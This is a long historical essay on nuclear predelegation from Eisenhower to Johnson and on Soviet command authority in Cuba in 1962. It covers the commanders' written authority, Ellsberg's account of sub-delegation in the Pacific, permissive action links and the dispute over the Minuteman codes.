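During a conventional Warsaw Pact invasion of West Germany in 1960 that had begun to overwhelm the American forces there, the head of the European Command would have been an authorizing commander. The general in charge of the Seventh Army, the main American force on the ground, would not have been one unless Eisenhower had specifically approved him.

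The invasion would clearly have counted as an attack. National Security Archive (2001) quotes a further test, that the enemy must strike major forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". An invasion on this scale would have met that test even if the enemy used no nuclear weapons. Burr uses the same example and concludes that the European commander would have had authority to respond with nuclear weapons.

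Nobody had attacked Washington in this example, so the president was probably alive and the lines to Europe might still have worked. The commander had to make every effort to call him that was consistent with saving his own forces. If the front was collapsing and he could not get through, he could have used nuclear weapons against the invading armies without the president's approval. By Quarles's account, he could also have struck them in East Germany or Poland, but not across the Soviet border.

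If the 1961 list also describes the position a year earlier, the commander would not have needed the West German government's permission to explode nuclear weapons in Germany. Using American bombers based in Britain, however, required a joint decision with the prime minister.

Eisenhower might well have given the same order. Burr notes that NATO then planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe, so the commander would have been carrying out established strategy. But a president can consider things that a general losing a battle cannot easily see, such as whether Moscow is about to offer a ceasefire. The rule also relaxed the duty to consult when the commander had the strongest reason to want approval.

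### A nuclear attack with Washington silent

In the second case, the head of the Strategic Air Command, at his headquarters in Nebraska, receives reports of nuclear explosions and cannot reach Washington. The readable parts of his orders assume that the president would normally order retaliation, but they allow the defense secretary to do so if the president and the Defense Department cannot communicate with each other. They also provide for a nuclear attack that leaves the commander unable to reach the Joint Chiefs.

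The commander had to authenticate the attack, and his orders allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible". Bundy's blunter summary names the Soviet Union as the target. If a commander had to identify the attacker himself, he might have had little information, since the orders assumed only that the president would know about as much as the Defense Department did, not that a cut-off headquarters would.

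On warning of an attack, the Strategic Air Command could gain time without committing to a nuclear strike by sending its alert bombers toward their targets under a procedure called positive control. Crews turned back at a set line unless they received a further definite order. If no word came from Washington, however, the commander himself would have had to give that order.

The orders to the Atlantic commander dealt more directly with a loss of communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and to try them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. A later paragraph, on retaliation, refers to this part of the orders for its method of authenticating an attack. Deletions obscure the details, but it appears that failure to reach anyone by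 any means could itself count as authentication.

This rule seems weaker than Eisenhower's September 1958 request that commanders know in fact that an attack had occurred. Silence is some evidence of an attack, especially if every independent link fails at the same time. But sabotage or a large technical failure could also cause it, and a commander at sea might have had no other source to check. The rule makes more sense as an answer to the "always" problem, because if a commander needed positive confirmation from Washington, the destruction of Washington would prevent retaliation.

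The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This gave some practical effect, at least for bombers, to the rule that his authority ended when communications returned.

### Major, minor and urgent

Eisenhower's edits removed some bad examples, but the instructions still relied on terms that nobody had defined precisely. They defined an attack as a major assault on major forces, and no released passage gives the number of ships or troops that made a force major. Eisenhower raised the example of a torpedoed carrier because he did not want two torpedoes to lead automatically to nuclear strikes on land, which suggests that even an attack on a carrier might not have qualified.

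The test of "evident intention" would exclude a stray shot, a border skirmish or the sinking of a single gunboat like the Panay. But it required a commander under fire to judge what the enemy meant to do next, when an opening raid and a limited reprisal might look much the same. The August 1958 draft also let him assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether such a submarine or aircraft might instead belong to a Middle Eastern country during fighting in that region.

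"Urgency of time" could mean two things. The orders to the Strategic Air Command justified predelegation by the danger that an attack would disrupt communications, which suggests that a commander could act only when he could not get through. But a commander with a working telephone might also believe that he would lose his forces if he waited for an answer, and Bundy's wording about preserving the command seems to cover that situation too. The addition of "clearly" required commanders to be surer before they acted but did not specify how long they should wait.

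Eisenhower knew that no written instructions could cover everything, and spoke of "an infinite variety of conditions". He therefore relied on a few men he trusted and had Gates talk to them. This was sensible, because a conversation can reveal a misunderstanding that a sealed letter would leave uncorrected. But commanders change posts every few years, and someone would have had to hold the same conversation with each successor.

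### What is still secret

Quarles had promised that the orders to individual commanders would deal with the hard cases, but those orders are the most heavily censored documents. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, reviewers deleted the subject line, the opening paragraphs and four complete pages. The copies in the Eisenhower Library are incomplete, and lines drawn across their pages suggest that later versions may have replaced them. These gaps make it impossible to tell whether the Atlantic commander ever received an answer about the torpedoed carrier.

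A government appeals panel released 23 pages of the general instructions, with deletions, in April 2001, after the National Security Archive had sought them for eight years. The Defense Department had apparently objected to full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect. Officials have also withheld details of who was allowed to know about the instructions.

Congress learned very little. In 1957 a general told its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the president had made a policy decision on advance authorization, which was not yet in force. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a January meeting, apparently in 1960, at which officials worried that the committee would ask again. Gray suggested asking its chairman to keep the question from coming up. Eisenhower thought they might simply say that he had taken the measures he considered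 necessary for major forces to defend themselves in extremely critical situations. That answer would have been true, but it would not have told the committee that a general could order an attack on the Soviet Union.

### Did the instructions add danger or contain it?

The political scientist Peter Roman called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" in the title of a 1998 article. His central question, which Burr quotes, was why elected leaders had "willingly reduced their control" over nuclear weapons and accepted greater danger. Roman wrote just before the fuller releases of 1998 and had not seen the 2001 text, which contains many of Eisenhower's restrictions. His criticism does not depend on those details, because predelegation gave a commander who lost contact with Washington an authority to start a nuclear war that he would not otherwise have had, under conditions he would have to interpret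 himself.

Burr argues that Eisenhower considered the risk tolerable because he had great confidence in his commanders and thought the situations in the instructions were unlikely to arise, since he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction. Burr also argued, in commentary for the National Security Archive on the 1998 releases, that presidents adopted the rules partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. A fight over Berlin seemed one of the most likely ways for a war to start. Eisenhower tried to keep a local war from automatically becoming a total one by forbidding commanders to answer an attack on forces in Europe with strikes on the Soviet Union.

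The edits of September 1958 support Burr, because Eisenhower objected to the draft on this point. But the restriction limited a danger that the authorization itself had largely created, since commanders without advance authority could not lawfully have struck the Soviet Union. Roman compares the instructions with having none, while Burr's argument is strongest when they are compared with the looser drafts that Eisenhower refused to sign. Whether the added danger was needless depends on how likely a successful surprise attack on Washington was. Secrecy weakens the case for accepting the danger, because an arrangement unknown to Soviet leaders could do little to deter them.

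Burr doubts whether the limits would have held in a war. Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war. If they had answered nuclear strikes on their armies in Germany with a nuclear attack on the United States, the rule protecting Soviet territory would no longer have applied.

The first unified American war plan, which Eisenhower approved and which took effect in April 1961, called for a massive opening strike. The Joint Chiefs estimated that alert forces alone would kill about 80 million people in the Soviet Union, or 37 percent of its population. It remains unclear how the plan related to Eisenhower's instructions, but a commander retaliating on his own would probably have had few smaller options ready. On January 19, 1961, the day before the presidential inauguration, Eisenhower and an aide showed John F. Kennedy the book containing the advance authorizations.

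## How Kennedy and Johnson narrowed commanders' freedom, 1961–1968

Eisenhower had wanted to personally approve any officer below his senior commanders who would hold advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In January 1961, within days of John F. Kennedy's inauguration, the analyst Daniel Ellsberg told the White House that the authority had already passed further down the chain of command in the Pacific.

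In 1961 Ellsberg worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mostly by the Air Force. That year he spoke to McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and later to Johnson. A decade later Ellsberg became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### What Ellsberg found in the Pacific

In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) describes joining a Navy research team in the fall of 1959 that was studying nuclear command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. Felt allowed the team to "talk to anyone, see anything", and over two years they visited every command post in the region, from Hawaii to Taiwan and the flagship of the Seventh Fleet. At Kadena, on Okinawa, Ellsberg saw single-seat fighter-bombers on alert with 1.1-megaton hydrogen bombs. When the team asked for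 a drill, the pilots raced to the runway in jeeps, and ten planes were ready within ten minutes. More than a thousand such aircraft were within range of the Soviet Union and China.

Ellsberg learned of Eisenhower's instructions to his senior commanders and found that Felt had sub-delegated the same authority to his own subordinates in case they lost contact with him. This mattered because the links from Hawaii to Washington and to the western Pacific each failed about once a day on average.

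The best-known example is a major who commanded a small air base at Kunsan, in South Korea. According to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), Ellsberg told a news conference that in 1960 the major had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against Russia and China. The bombs totaled about 13 megatons, nearly three times the explosive power of all the Genie air-defense rockets that the Air Force had planned to store. Berkeleyside's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), a review of Ellsberg's memoir, describes what seems to be the same case. It says that if atmospheric disturbance had cut the base's communications, the major could have assumed that the Soviet Union had attacked other American bases and launched his planes in response.

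Eisenhower's instructions also made an attack a condition for using nuclear weapons. An officer at a remote base might treat a dead radio as evidence of an attack, but radios failed daily, so it was very poor evidence. Suppose he made the pessimistic estimate that a Soviet attack was 10 percent likely in any given year. At one outage a day, he should have expected about 3,650 harmless outages for every attack. Even if he thought an attack was 10 percent likely in a single month of crisis, he should have expected about 300.

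Documents released since 1998 confirm one part of Ellsberg's account, that senior commanders held advance authority. This was still secret when he described it publicly in 1977. William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised the Pentagon, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that there were arrangements, never generally discussed, for General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command. He added that people thought Power "a rather strange individual" to hold that command. This reservation was serious because Eisenhower's system depended on trust in a handful of men.

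The evidence for the lower layers of delegation is Ellsberg's own account, and no published order shows Felt passing the authority down. *The Doomsday Machine Summary* says that commanders delegated their authority with Eisenhower's authorization. That is possible, but in December 1958 Eisenhower was still insisting that each case needed his specific approval. Ellsberg dates the delegation to 1958, while the surviving orders to individual commanders date from about December 1959. In 1977 he said he had seen Felt's authorization in Eisenhower's own handwriting, but the surviving orders to other commanders are memoranda from the Joint Chiefs. The documents on nuclear planning that Ellsberg had copied and meant to leak were lost in the 1970s, and much of his memoir draws on notes he made in that decade.

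None of this makes the story of the major unlikely. The newspaper reported that he had authority, but as Ellsberg quoted him, he was describing what he felt able to do, which is weaker than presidential authority. Even if he was mistaken, he could have launched an attack, because he had the planes and the bombs had no coded locks.

### Locks between possession and use

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Someone who holds a locked bomb can load it onto a plane and drop it, but it will not produce a nuclear explosion unless somebody has first entered the right code. According to the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004), the lock is meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who go rogue or come under pressure, and allies. Concern about allies was the original reason for it. Bellovin also quotes a weapons designer who thought the lock should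 be extremely hard to bypass.

In Europe, allies came closer than anywhere else to having American nuclear weapons in their hands. Allied aircraft stood on alert with American bombs, and allied crews helped operate American missiles in Italy and Turkey, with a few American custodians formally in control. In April 1961 Kennedy issued an order on securing weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, an index of presidential directives. Also in 1961, a task force studied the problem under General Earle Partridge, whose magazine interview had revealed the air-defense authority in 1957. According to a history that OpEdNews reposted, Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces. He also thought coded locks would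 help.

Kennedy then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what could be done quickly. Wiesner's answer is in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He identified four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the last:

1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
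4. making weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them by force.

Existing safeguards already partly met the first aim. The fourth could not be met until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with. Wiesner believed that the available locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter military units from acting on their own.

The equipment was fairly crude. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On some older bombs, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, a tiny nuclear weapon that soldiers might have carried close to the front, where the risk of losing control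 was probably greatest.

Wiesner offered five programs. The smallest would have locked only the missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that were on alert. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Although the original motive was suspicion of allies, this program covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces and those on aircraft carriers in European waters. In March 1963 the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority.

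Missile submarines were outside the order and had no comparable locks for decades. The case for locking their missiles was weaker, because no ally held them, a terrorist could hardly capture a submarine at sea, and several members of the crew had to cooperate to launch. A lock would also have been riskier on a submarine, because if the code did not reach a submerged crew, the missiles most likely to survive a Soviet attack would have been useless. According to the National Security Archive (2018), war planners in 1964 assigned cities and industry to their most survivable weapons, apparently the submarine missiles, so that they could destroy those targets "under all conditions". That assurance required leaving crews able to launch on their own, and they kept that ability until the 1990s.

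### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Missiles in silos needed a different kind of lock. According to War on the Rocks, technicians unlock the warhead's own permissive action link before they fit the warhead to a silo-based or submarine-launched missile. After that, only a lock on the launch process can stop the crew from firing it. The Minuteman, the Air Force's main long-range missile, therefore had to be "enabled" with a code before it would accept a launch command. A major who manages these codes today compared enabling to cocking a pistol in an interview with Air Force Global Strike Command. The crew still has to turn its keys to fire.

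Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, maintained that for years the code for the missiles' locks was 00000000. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts a conversation with Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who believed he had personally ensured that the missiles had special locks. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set them all to zero, and that every crew knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

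In response to questions from members of the House Armed Services Committee, the military said that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) cited Air Force manuals in reply. The 1973 edition instructed crews to keep the eight code wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering another number first. The 1978 edition, however, instructed crews to insert an unlock code. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a project to "eliminate" the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from it, after which the code would arrive with the launch order.

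The manuals give the normal setting but do not expressly give the setting during a launch. For that, Blair relies on the checklist and the memories of former crews. More importantly, the 1977 history shows that the launch centers held the code, whatever its digits were, because otherwise there would have been no need to remove it. Until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to launch, and the lock did nothing to stop them. The only barrier was the rule that several officers must act together.

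The change came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep during a shift. A sleeping officer weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a real lock made up for that. Blair's earlier essay had put more emphasis on his own warnings about terrorists.

Kennedy's 1962 order applied only to NATO weapons, so the zeros did not violate it. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on whether to fit such locks to Minuteman, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Once the Strategic Air Command had the locks, it defeated their purpose without telling the defense secretary, choosing "always" over "never." Blair says its officers worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard that might delay a wartime order.

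### Who holds the combination

A working lock can also cancel predelegation if the only copy of the code is in Washington and Washington is destroyed. The White House papers show that Wiesner understood this. He pointed out that the military could keep the combination at any level of command and, in an emergency, give it to the American custodian with the weapon. That would restore exactly "the state of readiness and control" that existed before the locks.

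The effect of a lock therefore depends on where the code is.

| Who holds the code | If Washington is destroyed | If a unit tries to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Washington only | A commander with advance authority cannot use it | The weapons stay locked |
| Washington and the senior commander | The commander can release the weapons | The weapons stay locked unless the commander helps |
| The custodian with the unit | The unit can fire without further help | The lock does not stop a custodian who cooperates |

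The arrangement in the middle row comes closest to what Eisenhower had wanted. The general in charge of a region could act if he lost contact with Washington, but a major at a remote base could not, whatever he believed about his orders. But the general would need to hold the code in peacetime, as Feaver and Geers stress in their objection to predelegation, so he could release the weapons at any time. This kind of lock therefore removes the risk of unauthorized use by junior officers but not by senior ones. The general would also need a working link to his units to send them the code. In the Pacific in 1960, that link failed daily, so the code might not have reached Kunsan.

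Wiesner also mentioned that using different codes for different weapons would keep some of the benefit even if codes were passed further down the chain of command. An officer with one code could then use only the weapons it unlocked.

### Kennedy keeps the instructions, and Johnson denies them

Kennedy did not revoke Eisenhower's instructions. Ellsberg had expected him to, and the part of the briefing about unauthorized war had particularly caught Bundy's attention. According to Ellsberg, Kennedy did not want to reverse a decision by the "great commander" who had preceded him. In July 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, sent him a three-page memorandum on delegating authority over the release and use of nuclear weapons. A State Department list of documents describes the memorandum but does not give its contents.

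By the time Kennedy died, he had begun to limit what officers could physically do in Europe but had not changed their written authority. Johnson reviewed that authority within four months of taking office.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reconstructs the review from partly censored papers. On the evening of March 4, 1964, Johnson met the Joint Chiefs and heard about a simplified and revised set of instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. His military aide took notes on who would decide if commanders could not reach the president. The vice president came first, but that office had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, so the aide wrote that "the power is in McNamara's hands."

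Under the law of succession, the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency, but the officials at the meeting seem to have been thinking of the military chain of command. Their mistake shows how easily people can confuse legal succession with devolution of command, even in a calm White House meeting. In a war, two men might each have believed that the decision was theirs.

McNamara recommended approval on March 14, and Johnson signed on March 26, on the understanding that little had changed since Eisenhower.

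If a nuclear attack on the United States had put the president and his successors out of reach, commanders could retaliate against the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc. General Andrew Goodpaster, by then at the Joint Staff, explained that March that the term covered every country in the bloc and all the satellites except Yugoslavia. A Soviet attack could therefore have led an American general to destroy China as well, even though Beijing's quarrel with Moscow was already public. China had no nuclear weapons at the time and did not test its first bomb until October 1964.

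This also seems hard to reconcile with the orders of about 1959, which had told the head of the Strategic Air Command to retaliate only against the enemy "identified as responsible". The rule may have changed, or officers may have taken the responsible enemy to be the entire bloc, which would have matched the first unified war plan. That plan did not distinguish between the Soviet Union and China, and General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had objected that it was "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing.

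By 1964 the war plan let the president withhold strikes on China or on certain Eastern European countries, the National Security Archive notes. The instructions for his absence still did not include those options, so they called for the most indiscriminate response when no elected leader was available to order it.

When Goldwater raised predelegation in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, though he had renewed it less than six months earlier. On September 22, according to the National Security Archive, Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson never corrected the record. His denial misled voters about one of the few nuclear questions raised directly in the campaign. It may also have made the instructions harder to fix, because debating them openly would have exposed the falsehood.

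### The meeting of October 14, 1968

Officials in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon kept discussing the instructions between 1965 and 1967, but most of that exchange is still secret. The instructions changed in the last months of Johnson's presidency. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, proposed the change in a memorandum of September 25, 1968, and the president took it up on October 14, during a day of meetings on the Vietnam War.

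Tom Johnson, an aide unrelated to the president, took the minutes, *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). Clifford began by explaining that the instructions covered the release of nuclear weapons if the president had been killed or could not be found. He said their purpose was "to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command". He then recommended three changes.

The first change concerned the size and targets of the response. The old orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. Under the new orders, commanders could respond against just one of the two countries and could limit the response. "We do not recommend full attack at all times," Clifford said, reasoning that an attack on the United States might be small or accidental.

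If a single Soviet missile had destroyed Washington by accident in 1967, the president and most of his successors would have been dead or out of contact, and a nuclear weapon would clearly have exploded on American soil. That would have met the conditions for retaliation, just as a planned attack would. The head of the Strategic Air Command would then have had orders for an all-out strike on the Soviet Union, China and their allies, even if Soviet leaders were trying to explain the accident. After the orders changed, he could have launched a smaller strike, or at least spared China.

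The second change required commanders to meet a conventional attack with conventional weapons, "not nuclear as is now in the plan". Eisenhower's instructions had allowed a general in Germany to use nuclear weapons if he was losing to a conventional invasion and could not reach Washington, but Clifford's proposal removed that authority.

The third change was administrative, in that commanders would receive the instructions and a separate summary of America's nuclear agreements with other countries, instead of a single document. The summary at least gave a general who had to act alone an up-to-date list of the governments he was obliged to consult.

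Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, called the revision essential. "This was dangerous," he said. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that all the chiefs and the commanders had been consulted and recommended approval. Three other service leaders briefly agreed. The president approved the changes the next day.

The discussion was so short that the exact scope of the old rule remains uncertain. Burr takes it to have required a full nuclear attack even after a conventional one. The notes can be read more narrowly, because Clifford treated the full response and the response to a conventional attack as separate matters and never said that the second had to be a full nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's later account supports the narrower reading, since it makes a confirmed nuclear explosion on American territory a condition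 of the all-out strike. On that reading, which fits Eisenhower's original limits better, the old instructions allowed local nuclear use against a conventional assault and reserved the strike on the whole bloc for a nuclear attack on the United States. Rostow had good reason to call the rule dangerous under either reading.

It is also unclear why the change took until 1968, even though McNamara had pressed for more flexible nuclear plans since the early 1960s. Burr points to the growth of the Soviet arsenal. By the late 1960s an all-out American strike could no longer prevent devastating retaliation, so a commander who overreacted would have caused his own country's destruction. In 1967 NATO also moved away from an automatic nuclear response to conventional attack.

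Burr describes the second change as a step toward a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the same package reminded commanders of their 1956 air-defense authority, which still let them fire nuclear weapons at hostile bombers before any enemy bomb had exploded.

No one at the meeting defined a limited response either, and the war plan offered little that could be called one. In 1969 its smallest option aimed about 1,750 nuclear weapons at Soviet nuclear forces. A general who wanted to answer one stray missile with restraint would have had to improvise a far smaller response, under great stress and possibly with damaged communications.

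The revision narrowed what commanders could do but required more judgment from them. The old order had been monstrous but simple to follow. Under the new one, a general had to work out which country had attacked, whether it had meant to, and how much force was enough. A president would face the same questions, and the general might have had only a few radar reports to go on. This was still much better than a rule that fixed the wrong response in advance. But predelegation cannot be made safer merely by making it more flexible, because somebody else has to make every choice the president leaves open.

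The Pentagon briefed the commanders on November 4 and sent out written instructions that month. The instructions set out how the "personal authority" of the heads of the air defense, strategic, Pacific and European commands would pass to someone else if a commander was unavailable. This provision is the closest the documents come to Ellsberg's account of the Pacific. But it was a plan for replacing a missing commander, and the published descriptions do not show that it gave authority to officers at individual bases. Censors have removed the date the new rules took effect.

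### After 1968

Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance file to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser. The available papers do not show whether Nixon kept the rules as they were. In 1977 Ellsberg said he had heard that Nixon renewed them "with certain modifications". He said he did not know what Jimmy Carter, who took office that year, had done.

The government reportedly planned to revoke commanders' authority in 1976, about when Bright thinks the air-defense permission ended. That March, a House subcommittee held hearings on who could order the first use of nuclear weapons. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, testified that the air defense command had held delegated authority under severe restrictions. He seriously doubted that Eisenhower had delegated anything wider, but documents have since proved him wrong. His mistake, almost twenty years after Eisenhower's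 decision, shows why denials by officials who were never told are weak evidence.

Later accounts conflict. Ellsberg came to believe that Carter had continued the practice and that every president since had "almost certainly" done the same, but he cited no order from those later presidents. His belief rests largely on the argument, quoted in an Arms Control Association review of his memoir, that there would be "no real basis for nuclear deterrence" if nobody outside Washington could launch a retaliatory strike. That is a good reason to expect some arrangement for retaliation, but a president might rely on submarines and on getting a successor to safety instead of predelegating authority.

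Blair wrote in 2020 that Bill Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled back predelegation around 1993. If so, either the 1976 plan was never fully carried out or a later president restored some of the authority. Blair added that Clinton and Perry did not collect the codes that the military already held, so officers would have lost permission to use the weapons but kept the ability. In 1998, the Washington Post's sources said that "some elements" of predelegation survived, but did not specify which.

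Under Carter and Ronald Reagan, officials also drew up elaborate continuity-of-government plans, meant to keep lawful successors alive and able to govern after a nuclear attack. In principle these plans could replace predelegation, because a surviving successor could give the launch order. But that successor would also have to know the system, and Brent Scowcroft, who had been Gerald Ford's national security adviser, said in 1981 that apart from the secretaries of state and defense, the possible successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command and control. When a journalist asked about predelegation in 1985, Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, replied, "There are contingency plans. I just really can't discuss them."

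The public record still doesn't show whether any American commander holds such authority today. Burr wrote in 2012 that it was impossible to tell whether predelegation survived in some form or whether continuity plans had replaced it. The censorship offers few clues. When reviewers released a 1968 cable on carrying out the war plans, they deleted an opening paragraph affirming that the president controls the use of nuclear weapons, even though other reviewers had published that paragraph in the 1990s.

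## Soviet nuclear weapons at Cuba in October 1962

In September 1962 the Soviet Defense Ministry drafted a predelegation order much like Eisenhower's. It would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he could not reach Moscow. The defense minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. When the missile crisis began in October, Pliyev's troops were therefore able to fire the weapons, but his authority to order their use was doubtful at best. The captain of a Soviet submarine nearby was in a similar position.

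### The weapons on the island

Most of the nuclear warheads the Soviet Union shipped to Cuba were for tactical weapons meant to fight off an invasion, not for the long-range missiles at the center of the crisis, which could hit American cities. National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for shorter-range Luna rockets, and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had added the rockets and bombs in September but rejected a proposal to also send 18 nuclear-armed Scud missiles.

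American intelligence did not detect any of the warheads. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal defense weapon. They spotted a Luna launcher in photographs from October 25 but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. Meanwhile, according to Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), the United States was preparing to bomb Cuba for several days and then land more than 90,000 soldiers.

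As far as the Archive's historians know, Pliyev's officers could not have fired the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow. The tactical weapons had no such protection. Kramer (1995), however, maintains in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that none of the nuclear weapons in Cuba had technical safeguards.

Pliyev still could not have used the weapons by himself. The warheads were stored separately, and he would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command. Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, said in 1992 that his officers would have released them only after receiving special codes of their own. These codes seem to have authenticated orders rather than locked the weapons. If so, they worked only as long as the custodians followed the procedure.

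### Was Pliyev ever authorized to use them?

Pliyev did receive orders dated September 8, signed by Malinovsky and Marshal Matvei Zakharov, chief of the General Staff. These orders, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), reserved any decision to use Soviet forces in combat for the Soviet government. The long-range missiles were to fire on a signal from Moscow, and the cruise missiles facing the American naval base at Guantánamo on a signal from the General Staff. Three infantry regiments had battalions of Lunas, but the orders contained no separate rule about who could fire them.

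The unsigned draft has the same date. According to Kramer, it applied only if Pliyev had lost his links to Moscow and all other means of defense had proved insufficient.

General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the main planners of the deployment, made the draft public. At a conference of American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis in Havana in January 1992, he said that the central command had authorized the use of tactical nuclear weapons if American troops landed. The draft he presented was unsigned, so his claim came to depend on what Malinovsky had told the commanders in person before they left for Cuba. Gribkov said that these oral instructions matched the draft, and many other Soviet officers later said they had received them too.

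Malinovsky's cables to Pliyev during the crisis are better evidence than these memories, but they don't entirely settle the matter. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) ordered Pliyev on October 22 to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces, "excluding the weapons of Statsenko's and of all Beloborodov's cargo". General Igor Statsenko commanded the long-range missiles, and Beloborodov's cargo was the nuclear warheads. Kramer reads this as a categorical ban on using them. It was close to one, but Pliyev apparently found it unclear. He asked for clarification, and Moscow repeated the directive on October 25.

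On October 26 Pliyev sent another cable. Its text is not available, so Kramer reconstructs it from Moscow's reply and from what Soviet officials said later. Pliyev apparently reported that Fidel Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike, and that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve this and to let him ready the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Malinovsky replied the next day, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow, and listed the missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft.

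Kramer concludes that Pliyev never had authority to use any nuclear weapon. The word "confirm" in Moscow's cable prohibiting their use supports this view, since it implies that a ban already existed. The National Security Archive's historians, however, think Soviet leaders would hardly have sent such a firm prohibition unless they feared that commanders in Cuba believed they could act alone.

Pliyev's request does not settle the question in Kramer's favor, even though a general who already had permission would not need to ask for it. The draft order would have applied only if Pliyev lost contact with Moscow, and on October 26 he was still in contact. He could have believed that he needed approval that day but would not need it once American bombs had cut his communications. Malinovsky's ban made no exception for a loss of contact, so taken literally it canceled any oral instructions. But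 it did not mention them, and a commander under attack might have wondered whether it was meant to cancel them.

Newer evidence has moved historians somewhat toward Kramer's view. According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, the Russian Defense Ministry declassified a set of files on the operation in May 2022, and Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok used them for an article in Foreign Affairs. Current (2023) quotes them as saying that the troops in Cuba clearly had no predelegated authority to launch nuclear missiles at the United States, and that it is "doubtful" they could have used tactical weapons against an invasion. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* still considers it difficult to make definitive assertions. Most likely, Pliyev had no formal authority but some of his officers believed he did.

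### Would they have fired anyway?

Many of the same historians think an American landing would have led to nuclear use whatever the orders were. The Archive's historians believe Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* also judges an invasion would most likely have brought nuclear strikes on Guantánamo and the landing forces. Glaeser has "little doubt" of it.

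This is probably too confident, because several groups of people would have had to break an explicit order together, and some of them were reluctant. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes Beloborodov's later statement that using tactical nuclear weapons would have been "the beginning of the end". But he wrote this long afterward, and he had not been under bombardment.

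An incident on October 27 shows that Pliyev's force might act without a superior's approval when it could not reach him. A Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. By Glaeser's account, Pliyev had ordered his officers not to fire without his explicit confirmation, but he was ill and they could not reach him. His deputies acted in what they believed was good faith. They had been up all night expecting an invasion, and they had been trained to expect that bombers would usually follow reconnaissance planes.

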